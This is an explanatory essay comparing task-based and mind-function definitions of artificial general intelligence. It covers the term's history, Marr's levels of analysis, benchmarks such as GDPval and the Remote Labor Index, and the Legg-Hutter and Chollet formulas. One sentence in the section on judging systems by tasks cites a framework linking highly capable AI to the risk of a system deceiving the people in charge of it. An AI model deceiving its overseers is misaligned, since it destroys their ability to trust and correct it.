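# Two ways to define artificial general intelligence: by the tasks a system performs and by the functions of the human mind

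## What AGI means and two ways to define it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a computer system whose intelligence is about as broad as a person's. It would do many kinds of things, unlike a chess or translation program, which does only one. Breadth is separate from strength. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), George Musser contrasts a pocket calculator, which beats every human at arithmetic but can do nothing else, with the first large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word), which were weak but broad.

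Beyond that, researchers disagree. Some define AGI by what a system can do, usually by naming a range of tasks and a level of performance. Others define it by the functions of the human mind. Some of this second group list human mental abilities and test for them by behaviour, while others require the system to work internally the way the mind does.

A system that does most office work well, such as drafting contracts, reconciling accounts and answering customers, but keeps no lasting memory of the previous day would come closer to AGI under the task-based definition than under the one based on mental functions. Recent results make such a system plausible. In December 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reported that its model GPT-5.2 Thinking had won or tied 70.9% of blind comparisons with experienced professionals on well-specified work tasks, according to the Argentine news site Infobae.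 GPT-5, a slightly older model, had scored zero for storing long-term memories on the scale proposed in *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025).

On a task-performance definition, AGI is a system that does a stated range of tasks at a stated level, however it does them. If the range is office work, an assistant that does the work at that level qualifies even if it forgets what it was told and has to be briefed again every morning. Its forgetting matters only where it makes the work worse. The same assistant might not qualify under OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", because a system that needs a daily briefing is not very autonomous.

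On an ability-map definition, AGI is a system that tests show matches people on every item in a list of human mental abilities. The office system fails this definition because the list includes memory. Hendrycks and colleagues include it, and so does *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which sets out Google DeepMind's list of ten faculties.

The other two definitions don't settle whether the office system is an AGI. Under a learning-efficiency definition, an AGI must acquire new skills about as efficiently as humans do. The office system might learn a new accounting routine in minutes on Tuesday and have to relearn it on Wednesday, so the result depends on whether the tester counts the relearning. Under a mechanism definition, an AGI's internal processes or organisation must match those of the human mind in the respects that matter, and no amount of finished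 office work could establish that. If engineers attached a database and the system began to pass memory tests, someone who held an ability-map definition would have to give it credit, but someone who held a mechanism definition could still ask whether searching a file is the same process as remembering.

These differences matter more than they once seemed to, because AI systems are far above the human level on some abilities and far below it on others. A system may therefore meet one definition years before it meets another. Helen Toner, who writes on AI policy, points out that if AI had progressed smoothly from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a human, a system might have met all the definitions at roughly the same time. People who announce that AGI has arrived do not always say which definition they mean. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found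 no definition or test in either of the two best-known announcements of September 2026.

### Where the term came from

Judging machine intelligence by behaviour goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) thought the question "Can machines think?" too vague to be worth answering directly and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. A machine then takes the man's part, and Turing asks whether the interrogator goes wrong as often as before. Later versions dropped the man and the woman, so the judge in the usual "Turing test" only has to tell a human from a machine.

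Turing saw that the game might be unfair to machines, because a machine could do something that deserves to be called thinking, yet do it so differently from a person that it would be recognized as a machine. He called this objection very strong, but answered that it need not trouble anybody if a machine did play well. He therefore meant success in the game to count for much more than failure. He also wanted to admit machines whose builders could not satisfactorily describe how they worked. He considered it a superficial similarity that computers and nervous systems both use electricity, and thought that anyone comparing the two should look for "mathematical analogies of function".

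The phrase "artificial general intelligence" appeared in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about arms races. Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, wrote it to warn of what automated weapons production might do to relations between states. He defined advanced AGI as AI systems that match or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that are usable in almost any phase of industrial or military operations that would otherwise need a human intelligence. This definition covers both the machine's internal properties, such as complexity and speed, and the work it can do. Strictly, a simple, slow program that ran a factory perfectly would not qualify. But Gubrud went on to say that such systems could be modeled on the brain but did not have to be, and did not have to be conscious. What mattered to him was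 that they could replace human brains in tasks from running a mine to planning a battle. Burnell and colleagues leave out "industrial or military" when they quote him, which makes a definition about production and war read more like a general account of intelligence.

The term spread through a book rather than through Gubrud's paper. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Ben Goertzel recalls that he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a collection on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Its working title was "Real AI", which they feared would cause trouble. Goertzel emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel dates this to "2002 or so". Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, date it to 2001, the year work on the collection began according to Temple University's web page *Artificial General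 Intelligence*. According to both accounts, nobody involved knew of Gubrud's paper, which Goertzel heard about a few years later.

Two of Goertzel's reasons for keeping the name are relevant to the later dispute. He liked its echo of the "g factor", the general intelligence that IQ tests are supposed to measure, which links the name to the psychology of human abilities. He also wanted to avoid "strong AI", because the philosopher John Searle had already used that phrase for a claim about whether machines really have minds. The book's own definition, which Burnell and colleagues quote, contains precedents for both of the rival definitions. It combines a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, the ability to solve varied problems in varied contexts, and the ability to learn to solve problems unknown when the system was built.

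### Three senses of "functional"

The word "functional" causes much confusion because writers on AGI use it for a system's results, for the faculties of the mind, and for a theory in philosophy.

A "functional" definition of AGI can mean one based on what a system accomplishes. Weak Layer's blog post *Humanitas ex machina* uses the word this way. It describes testing a system on everything from changing a nappy to building a financial model as "the functional approach", and treats measuring the faculties of intelligence as the alternative.

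The mind's faculties are also "functions" in an older sense of the word, as digestion is a function of the gut. *AGI and Reflexivity* (2016) lists the higher functions of the human mind as managing goals, attention, emotions, inference and analogy, blending concepts, and deliberation. A definition of AGI "by function" could therefore mean one by tasks or one by faculties, and readers have to infer which from the context.

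Functionalism in philosophy is a separate idea, which Hilary Putnam introduced in 1960. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) summarises its central claim as being that a mental state is defined by its role, meaning how it relates to inputs, outputs and the system's other mental states. Pain, the textbook example, is caused by injury and leads to wincing, the belief that something is wrong and the wish for the pain to stop. On this view, any state that plays that role is pain, whether the system is made of neurons or silicon, because the definition depends on the system's internal organisation rather than its material.

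Critics often miss that last point. *AGI as Second Being* (2025) presents functionalism as the view that a system is intelligent if its inputs and outputs are indistinguishable from a human's, whatever goes on inside, and objects that this reduces theory-building to lookup tables. Salvaggio (2026) gives a similar account in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*. Both accounts are closer to behaviourism. A gigantic table with a stored reply for every possible conversation might match a person's outputs exactly, but no parts of it would be related to each other as a belief is to a wish, so a functionalist of Putnam's kind can deny that it has either. If philosophical functionalism supports any definition of AGI, then, it supports a version of the mechanism definition, which is nearly the opposite of what "functional" suggests when the word refers to results.

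The label "functional AGI" is just as loose, and it has no agreed source. In a column of 4 October 2026, Infobae used it for AI that writes, programs and operates a computer as a person would, on well-defined tasks and under human supervision. The column contrasted this with a "robust" AGI that remembers, learns from experience and can work alone. *2026*, an essay by the venture-capital firm Sequoia Capital, offered "a functional definition, not a technical definition", in which AGI is the ability to figure things out and how this happens matters less than that it happens. Envisioning's online glossary entry *Functional AGI* requires a system to perform virtually any economically valuable cognitive task autonomously. The forgetful office system could therefore be functional AGI by Infobae's definition but not by Envisioning's.

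### What a system computes, how, and in what

A framework from the study of vision offers a cleaner way to sort the definitions. The neuroscientist David Marr argued in his 1982 book *Vision* that fully understanding any information-processing system requires describing it at three levels: what the system computes and why, what procedure it uses, and what physical medium it runs on.

For example, some diners want the total of a restaurant bill, which is the same whatever order they add the prices in. One diner adds the columns and carries the tens. Another rounds every price up to a whole number and subtracts the excess at the end. A phone converts the prices to binary and adds them in that form. All three compute the same sum. The two diners use different procedures in the same medium, a human brain, while the phone uses a third procedure in a different medium. A child could follow the phone's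 procedure with pencil and paper, which would be the same procedure in another medium. A waiter who sees only the totals cannot tell which procedure or medium produced them.

Task-performance definitions place AGI at the level of what a system computes. Learning-efficiency definitions also belong at that level, though they concern how quickly a system comes to compute something new. Mechanism definitions start at the level of procedure, and the strictest also require a particular material, something like living tissue. Philosophical functionalism belongs roughly at the level of procedure, since it concerns how a system is organised, whatever it is made of.

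The ability map sits between the other two definitions, since it takes its list of abilities from the human mind, as a mechanism definition would, and its evidence from behaviour, as a task-performance definition does. Burnell and colleagues place their map at Marr's top level because they want to know what a system can accomplish and take no position on the mechanism. But their list comes from psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science, which arrived at it by studying people, partly through brain scans and patient studies. In the restaurant, a tester using the ability map would give separate marks for reasoning with numbers, holding them in memory and noticing one's own mistakes, although the waiter only wants the total.

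Burnell and colleagues argue for assessing each of the ten faculties, even if a system performs well overall. They hypothesize that a system with a serious weakness in any faculty will probably fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do. This hypothesis is about tasks, and it could be false for some faculties. They also think some aspects of human cognition will likely prove irrelevant to artificial systems. If the hypothesis is false for a faculty, keeping that faculty on the list would mean valuing resemblance to humans for its own sake, which needs a separate argument.

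Marr's scheme also fits addition better than it fits AGI, because nobody can specify office work, let alone everything a human mind can do, as exactly as addition. Testers therefore have to sample tasks, and two systems that give the same answers on every sampled task may give different answers on the next one. Knowing how a system gets its answers helps to predict what it will do outside the test, so its procedure can matter as evidence even to someone who defines AGI purely by tasks.

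### Benchmarks, harnesses and human baselines

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that people use to compare systems. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions during a test. A human baseline is the scores that a described group of people gets on the same tasks under the same conditions.

The harness can change a result a great deal. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar game-like environments that come without instructions. AGI Society reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with the standard harness of ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, and 99.9% with a harness that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. The two runs also used different effort settings, according to Infobae, so the harness may not explain the whole gap. Similarly, a harness could keep a diary for the forgetful office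 system and feed it back each morning. Whether the system then remembers yesterday depends on whether the harness counts as part of it. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including built-in tools, partly because developers often do not disclose the inner workings and the parts may not be separable. They admit the drawback that this is like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator.

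"Human level" also depends on which people the system is compared with. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who get the same instructions, response format and tools as the machine. OpenAI instead compared its models with experienced professionals from 44 occupations on work tasks. A system may draft a lease better than most adults in the first group but worse than a property lawyer.

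## AGI defined by the tasks a system can do

A task-based definition of AGI has to specify which tasks count, how much weight each one gets, how well the system must do them, which people set the standard, and what conditions the system works under, including time, money, tools and human help. The definition "AI that can do anything a person can do" specifies none of these, so two people can accept it and still disagree about whether a particular system is AGI.

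Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, puts most of this into a formula. In simplified notation it reads:

S = Σ w(t) × s(t, B), summed over all tasks t

Here s(t, B) is the system's score on task t when it works within a budget B, which limits its computing power, memory, practice, time and tools. The weights w(t) add up to 1, so S is a weighted average. Majumdar also offers a stricter version, the score that a system reaches on all but a small share of the tasks. Suppose one system scores 0.9 on every task, while another scores 1 on 90% of them and 0 on the rest. Both average 0.9. Under the stricter version, if the tester tolerates failure on only 5% of the tasks, the first system still gets 0.9 but the second gets 0.

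A task-based definition uses human performance to set the pass mark, so someone has to find out what score a median accountant, for example, would get. Majumdar argues that "human-level" has no well-defined meaning because people differ so much in schooling, culture and access to tools. That is a fair objection to the phrase on its own, but a definition can specify a particular group.

### Jobs, economic value, levels and hours

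Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, chose paid jobs as the tasks. In 2005 he suggested replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". To pass, AI programs must be able to "perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans" (quoted in Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis*). The examples on his lecture slides include receptionist, financial examiner and computer programmer, but also housekeeping cleaner and roofer's helper, so a system that works only at a screen cannot pass. *What is AGI?* (2013), from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, ranks the employment test as more demanding than Goertzel's proposal that a robot enrol at a university and earn a degree. Nilsson wanted to measure progress by the fraction of jobs that machines can do, which depends on whether occupations or workers are counted. Cashiering is one occupation among hundreds but employs a great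 many people, so a machine that mastered it would raise the fraction much more if workers were counted.

OpenAI's charter specifies the kind of task, economically valuable work, and requires autonomy. But the "humans" whom a system must outperform could be average people or the specialists who do each job, and "most" of that work could mean most tasks, most working hours or most wages. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, like that the charter disregards how a system works and uses economic value as a yardstick. But they note that artistic creativity and emotional intelligence may have no clear price, and that a law could keep a capable system out of a job and so prevent it from producing the value. The usual economic accounts are also an odd guide to intelligence, since they count a nanny's care for a toddler but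 not a parent's identical care. The charter does not mention physical work. Morris and colleagues infer that OpenAI did not intend to include it, because the company closed its robotics division in 2021.

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind reviewed nine earlier definitions of AGI and drew six principles from them. A definition should concern what a system can do rather than how it does it. It should require quality as well as breadth, so a chatbot that will discuss anything but is often wrong does not qualify. Physical skills are optional, but the system must be able to learn new skills and recognise when it needs help. A system that can do the work qualifies even if it is not deployed. The tasks should resemble things people value in real life, even if those are harder to score. Finally, a definition should set out stages of progress towards AGI instead of a single endpoint.

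They arrange the stages in a grid, with performance on one axis and generality, which is either narrow or general, on the other.

| Level | Performance required | A narrow example | General systems in September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
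| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | The chess computer Deep Blue | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None |

The percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's English prose is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. A general system is rated at a given level if it reaches that level on most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues judged that the best language models of 2023 were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, and rated them Emerging overall.

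The grid defines the required level and the comparison group precisely but the tasks only vaguely. Morris and colleagues deliberately propose no benchmark. They leave open which tasks belong in the set, whether some should be compulsory and what share a system must pass, though they expect that share to be very high but probably not 100%. They match OpenAI's charter to the Exceptional level. Yet a system that beat the average worker at most jobs would also "outperform humans" in a plain sense, and it might be only Competent. The charter's threshold could therefore be the 50th percentile or the 99th, depending on which humans it means.

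The AI researcher Richard Ngo instead specifies the conditions by limiting the human's time. He calls a system a "t-AGI" if it outperforms most experts at most mental tasks when each expert has time t to finish. A one-second AGI would have to recognise objects in pictures and tell whether sentences are grammatical. A one-minute AGI would answer questions about a short text, and a one-hour AGI would sit exams, diagnose patients and give legal opinions. At one month the tasks include founding a start-up and writing an operating system. At one year they include basically everything, because people can nearly always split longer projects into parts. Ngo compares systems with experts because most people have never learned to program or to play chess well, so "better than most humans at chess" is a weak and rather meaningless standard. He doesn't limit the system's computing power, because a system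 that can do a task at all usually doesn't need much.

Ngo's scale usefully turns a yes-or-no question into a matter of degree without requiring anyone to invent levels. It also relies on a testable assumption that the length of a task is a good guide to how hard it is for machines. METR, which evaluates AI models, relies on a similar idea when it measures the length of task that a model completes half the time. The results from freelance work described below are evidence against this assumption outside programming.

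### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter took the task-based approach as far as it can go. In *Universal Intelligence*, published in 2007, they included every task that a computer could pose and let a mathematical rule set the weights:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

The symbol π stands for the agent, a rule that picks the next action based on everything the agent has observed so far. Each μ is an environment, a process that a computer program could run and that returns an observation and a reward after every action. Examples include a game of noughts and crosses against a fixed opponent and a simulated stock market. E is the set of all such environments whose rewards add up to no more than 1, which keeps any one environment from dominating the sum. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in environment μ.

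K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long has a weight of 1/1,024, while one that needs 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. A simple environment therefore counts for more than a complex one, as in an intelligence test where simple patterns come before obscure ones. Υ, the Greek capital upsilon, is the weighted total, which Legg and Hutter call the agent's universal intelligence.

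This is the limiting case of Majumdar's formula. The set of tasks is as large as it can be, the budget is unlimited, and there is no human comparison group or pass mark, so the formula ranks agents but doesn't determine which of them are AGIs. It only partly removes human choice from the weights, because the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. For any two languages, the lengths differ by at most a fixed number of bits, but a difference of 20 bits changes a weight by a factor of about a million.

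Nobody can compute Υ, because nobody can compute K in general. A programmer who finds a 500-bit program for some environment knows that K is at most 500. To show that K is exactly 500, the programmer would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those run for a very long time and others never finish, and Turing proved that no general procedure can tell them apart. The sum also has infinitely many terms. A tester could roughly estimate Υ by running an agent on a sample of short programs, but the sample would again be a finite set of tasks that somebody chose.

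Majumdar similarly argues that no program can meet a definition that demands success at every task if the tasks include every problem one can state, because some of those problems can't be solved by any program. If the definition leaves those problems out, its meaning depends entirely on which tasks remain. Legg and Hutter avoid asking for the impossible by requiring a high average rather than success at every task, but anyone testing a real system still has to choose a smaller set of tasks and decide how much each one matters.

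### How the weights change the verdict

Suppose a system completes 90% of 80 short tasks and 10% of 20 long projects. It succeeds on 72 tasks and 2 projects, or 74 out of 100, so by count it does most of the work. If the projects account for 60% of the pay, its success rate weighted by pay is 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 10% = 42%, which is less than half. If each short task takes a person one hour and each project takes 30, the projects account for 600 of the 680 hours, and the success rate weighted by hours is about 19%.

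These three figures all describe the same system. If the projects carry a share p of the weight, its success rate is 0.9 − 0.8p, which falls below one half when p exceeds 50%. The phrase "most economically valuable work" in OpenAI's charter seems to favour weighting tasks by pay, but "most" could also refer to the number of tasks.

Majumdar makes a stronger claim, that arbitrarily small changes in the mix of tasks can stop a system from qualifying as an AGI. How serious this is depends on what "small" means. If a tester moves 1% of the weight from some tasks to others, a score between 0 and 1 can change by at most 0.01, so the verdict can flip only if the score was already close to the threshold. Slight changes to every task, such as rewording all the instructions, should worry readers of benchmark results more, because a system that fails on the new wording could lose its entire score.

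Another problem with weighting tasks by pay is that AI changes what people earn. If AI makes translation almost free, translation will make up a smaller share of earnings, and a system will get less credit for doing it. The remaining high-paid work will tend to be work that machines still do badly. A charter-style definition based on current wages could therefore become harder to meet as systems improve. Using wages from a fixed year, such as 2018, would avoid this.

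### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

GDPval is OpenAI's test of office work. Its designers picked 44 occupations from the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP, choosing ones in which people do much of the work on a computer. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in all, as Brand and Burnham (2026) explain in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment maker prepares a price quote, and in another, a supervisor at a private investigation firm writes up an insurance claim from two field reports. The tasks take professionals about seven hours on average. Experts compare the system's product with a human professional's and either pick a winner or call a tie. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had won or tied 74% of the time, and Brand and Burnham thought that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 might do better still. Because each occupation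 has 30 tasks, a plain average gives every occupation the same weight, however many people work in it.

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) also compares machines with professionals, and machines do far worse on it. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, built it mostly by buying samples of past work from freelancers on the marketplace Upwork, at an average of $41 each. Each of the 240 projects consists of a client's brief, the input files and the product the professional delivered. One brief asks for a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company, and another for a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone. The projects took the freelancers 28.9 hours on average, with a median of 11.5.

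Three human evaluators decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the system's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. Their agreement is 94.4%, according to the leaderboard *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* from Scale AI, which runs the test with the Center for AI Safety. When the benchmark came out in October 2025, the best system completed 2.5% of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by mid-2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, ahead of Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. These scores predate the release of GPT-6 Astra.

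GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval and 2.5% on the RLI, so a difference between models cannot explain the gap, though GPT-5.2 ran at a higher effort setting on GDPval. A tie with the professional counts as a success in both scores.

The kind of product probably matters most. GDPval's tasks are mainly research and writing, and the output is text, spreadsheets or PDFs. RLI projects tend to produce visual or audio work, because the designers left out anything that evaluators could not judge in a web viewer. That rule excluded back-end programming, at which language models are relatively good. In a sample of failed RLI projects, 45.6% were of poor quality, some of them "child-like", and 35.7% were incomplete, for example because a video broke off early. The tasks also come from different sources. Experts invented GDPval's tasks for the test, while most RLI projects were paid work for real clients,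 who had fiddly requirements.

Brand and Burnham also point to the greater length of RLI projects, but later results weaken that explanation. The Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long they took a human and found that the systems' success rate did not fall with length, and if anything rose slightly. Systems finished some digital art and coding in minutes that would take a person hours, but failed to transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly. This is also a problem for Ngo's scale, because if success does not fall with length, a system might meet the standard for one-day tasks and miss it for one-minute tasks, and a single value of t would not describe it. The evidence is limited because it covers one collection of freelance work and the best model fails more than four-fifths of it. The Center also accepts that longer tasks are harder for AI in specific domains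 such as coding.

Part of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% may come from more time and better tools rather than better models. Brand and Burnham report that the first systems had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. The Center for AI Safety later gave each system up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. The spending limit was $50 per project for most models but $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. The median freelancer charged $200. A system that can do a job only at nearly the price a person charges would meet the charter's definition but might have little effect on who gets hired.

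The RLI also provides a real version of the weighting example. Besides counting completed projects, Mazeika and colleagues measure "dollars earned", the total price of the projects a system completes. All the projects together are worth $143,991, and half of them cost $200 or less. A system that completed only that cheaper half would have an automation rate of 50% but earn less than 17% of the money.

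Even a perfect score on either benchmark would not show that a system can do "most economically valuable work". In both, the system receives complete instructions and produces one finished product. Brand and Burnham note that it doesn't have to find out what a vague client wants, respond to feedback or work around a company's policies. The RLI excludes tutoring and customer service because they involve talking to the client. Brand and Burnham expect high scores to mean that workers delegate more tasks and spend their time planning and checking, much as programmers have begun to do.

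A much larger study suggests that progress on text-based work is broad. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, collected more than 60,000 evaluations of AI performance from experienced workers, covering over 6,000 tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. Ability mostly rose gradually across many tasks at once, with little sign of "crashing waves", or sudden jumps on a narrow set of tasks. But the study included only text-based tasks that a language model could address, so its findings are compatible with the RLI's very uneven results.

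### Why judge a system by its tasks

This approach is attractive mainly because it does not require a theory of the mind. Morris and colleagues observe that scientists have no agreed method for telling whether a machine is conscious, and that language models succeed without learning the way people do. Anyone who required human-like learning in the definition would have to explain why the way a system learns matters to someone who only wants a lease drafted. Morris and colleagues would still consider measures of internal processes if researchers become better at interpreting those processes.

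Defining AGI by tasks also ties it to the reasons people care about it. Governments want to know whether a system could displace workers or help someone build a weapon, and both depend on what it can do. The Levels framework associates Expert AGI with the risk of mass job losses, and Exceptional AGI with the risk that a system deceives the people in charge of it. The ability to remember word lists doesn't bear directly on policy decisions, though it may help predict abilities that do.

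Outsiders can also check a claim that a system is an AGI. A critic can show that it isn't one at a given level by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. Confirming the claim is harder, because no test covers every task. Morris and colleagues propose a "living" benchmark to which testers keep adding new tasks. A system that passes most of them, including the new ones, is general for practical purposes, and any undiscovered failures are likely to be too obscure to matter. That last point is less convincing for dangerous or safety-critical work, where an obscure failure can cause serious harm.

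### Who chooses the tasks

A task-based definition that leaves details unspecified makes it easier to claim that AGI has been achieved. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, points out that "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" doesn't specify which humans, tasks or conditions, and that the choice of these can move company valuations and trigger or delay regulation. The paper applies several families of definition to the claim that existing systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under the performance-based family. Aguilera Briones alone selected and scored the definitions, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the result is more an illustration than a finding, but it does show that performance-based definitions are the easiest to satisfy by carefully selecting the humans,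 tasks and conditions.

OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* is a milder example. It opens with scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, which contains very hard mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests learning in unfamiliar games. The ARC-AGI-3 score is the higher of the model's two results on that test. The announcement also claims a lead in professional work, but neither benchmark samples the economically valuable work named in OpenAI's charter.

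The best remedy is to take the tasks from a list that someone drew up for another purpose, and to fix the weights and the pass mark before testing. GDPval and the study by Mertens and colleagues both draw on the Department of Labor's catalogue, and the RLI uses Upwork's job categories. Some choice always remains, because testers have to drop tasks the test cannot handle. Of Upwork's 64 categories, Mazeika and colleagues considered 43 eligible and covered 23. But they published their rules for exclusion, so critics can dispute specific decisions, such as leaving out back-end programming. Testers could also report results weighted by number of tasks, by hours and by pay, so that readers can see whether the verdict depends on the weighting.

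OpenAI built GDPval and sells some of the models it tests, but that interest in the result does not necessarily invalidate the test. When the analysis firm Artificial Analysis ran its own version on the public tasks, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 came out well ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.2. That version used another AI model as the judge and compared systems only with each other, so it did not measure how either model compared with a professional.

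### Leaked answers and faulty tests

A system may also do well because the answers were in its training data. Mazeika and colleagues guard against this by keeping 230 of the 240 RLI projects private and blocking web addresses where parts of the finished work appear. Brand and Burnham warn that other sites may have copies of that work. They also found that about 5% of GDPval tasks assume a date that has since passed. One requires a forecast-style analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is easier for a system that can look up what happened.

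Private tasks help most when the system's developer has no access to them. OpenAI holds GDPval's 1,100 private tasks, so outsiders have to trust OpenAI not to train on them. Secrecy also makes errors harder to find, since critics of the Remote Labor Index can examine only its ten public projects. Epoch AI rates the index "Not enough info" in its catalogue of benchmarks.

SWE-bench Verified, a coding test that almost everyone used, turned out to have two serious defects. It gives a model 500 real problem reports from open-source software projects and runs automated tests on the model's fixes. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit and said that the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability. Leading models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them (at least 82 problems, or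 about a sixth of the benchmark) had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. In September 2026 Epoch AI's page on SWE-bench Verified rated it "Flawed". Leaked problems raise a score and faulty tests lower it, so nobody could correct the old scores by adding or subtracting a few points.

Human graders avoid the fault that OpenAI found because they can recognise a correct solution that the test's designer did not foresee. They are slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried to replace them with an AI judge. The judge ranked the AI models in nearly the right order but gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, compared with 6.25% from human evaluators. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its actual 3D model was crude and untextured. To catch that, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right software and inspect it, which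 is the kind of work that AI systems still do badly. An AI judge is therefore accurate enough to compare systems, but not to decide whether any of them has reached the human level.

A field trial would be a better check on all these problems. A researcher could randomly assign incoming jobs to the system or to a professional, let paying clients judge the results without knowing who or what did the work, and check months later whether the building plans or the software had held up. This would test capability without requiring anyone to hand over a whole occupation, so it fits the principle that potential matters more than deployment. It would also include the vague requests and changes of mind that benchmarks leave out.

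Labour-market data are a poor substitute, although they come from real work. Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, estimated US public firms' exposure to AI agents from how closely their share prices move with the use of agents. Firms one standard deviation more exposed had 2.11% lower growth in job postings over the next six months, and the decline was concentrated in non-senior jobs. A firm may post fewer jobs because agents do the work well, because managers expect them to, or because something else affects both its shares and its hiring. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a joint study with Upwork, reported shifting demand for freelance work and larger budgets for AI-related projects. Both companies have a commercial stake in the subject, and a change in demand does not show whether a machine could have done the job.

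## AGI defined by how efficiently a system learns new tasks

Leaked answers are an extreme case of a wider problem with judging a system by its skill. A developer who knows the tasks in advance can raise a system's score by giving it more practice or building in more knowledge, without necessarily making it better at anything else. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet calls this "buying" skill and concludes that researchers should measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much it practised.

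His simplest example is a program that stores game situations along with the best move in each. In a new situation, it looks up the most similar stored one and copies the move. With enough stored situations, it could master any video game for which developers can generate unlimited training data, yet it would barely generalise. OpenAI Five, which played the team strategy game Dota 2, was similarly brittle. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players, but within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it.

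Skill is better evidence of intelligence in people than in machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so someone who plays it well must be good at learning and can probably learn other things. The same inference fails for Deep Blue, because its engineers worked out how a machine could play chess and programmed it to play that way. Chollet argues that no task can show intelligence in a machine unless the task is to learn a broad range of new ones. This is his reply to AI researchers, who often complain that critics dismiss each task as soon as a machine can do it.

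He accepts that skill is the right measure when people want a system only to perform a particular task. A firm that sells household robots wants more than that, because its engineers can't plan for every kitchen.

### The formula

Chollet defines a system's intelligence as its efficiency at acquiring skill over a range of tasks, taking into account its prior knowledge, its experience and how hard it is to generalise from practice to the test. In simplified notation:

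I = average over tasks of [ value × skill × G / (P + E) ]

The value of a task is how much people care about it. P, for priors, is the share of the solution that the system contains before it practises. The solution here is the shortest program that does the task well enough. E, for experience, is the relevant new information the system receives during practice, measured on the same scale. The full formula also averages over the different courses of training a system might go through.

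G, the difficulty of generalising, is the share of the solution still missing once you have the system's starting knowledge and the simplest program that gets every practice example right. Suppose a program has to label points on a line as true or false, and it practises on −0.75, which is false, and 0.15, which is true. A very simple rule that fits both is "true if above zero". If the test point is −0.1 and its correct label is true, that rule fails, so G is above zero. A longer program that remembered both practice points and copied the label of the nearer one would get it right.

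Suppose two systems learn the same card game and reach the same score, and both have a skill and value of 1, a P of 0.1 and a G of 0.5. The fast learner needs only 10 rounds, so its E is 0.4. The slow learner needs 100 because it has to see the same information repeatedly, so its E is 0.9. The formula gives the fast learner 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 1 and the slow learner 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.5, although they would score the same on a test of skill. A third system reaches that score after a round or two because its programmers built in nine-tenths of the solution. Its P is 0.9, which leaves little to generalise, so G and E might both be 0.05, giving it 0.05 / (0.9 + 0.05), or about 0.05.

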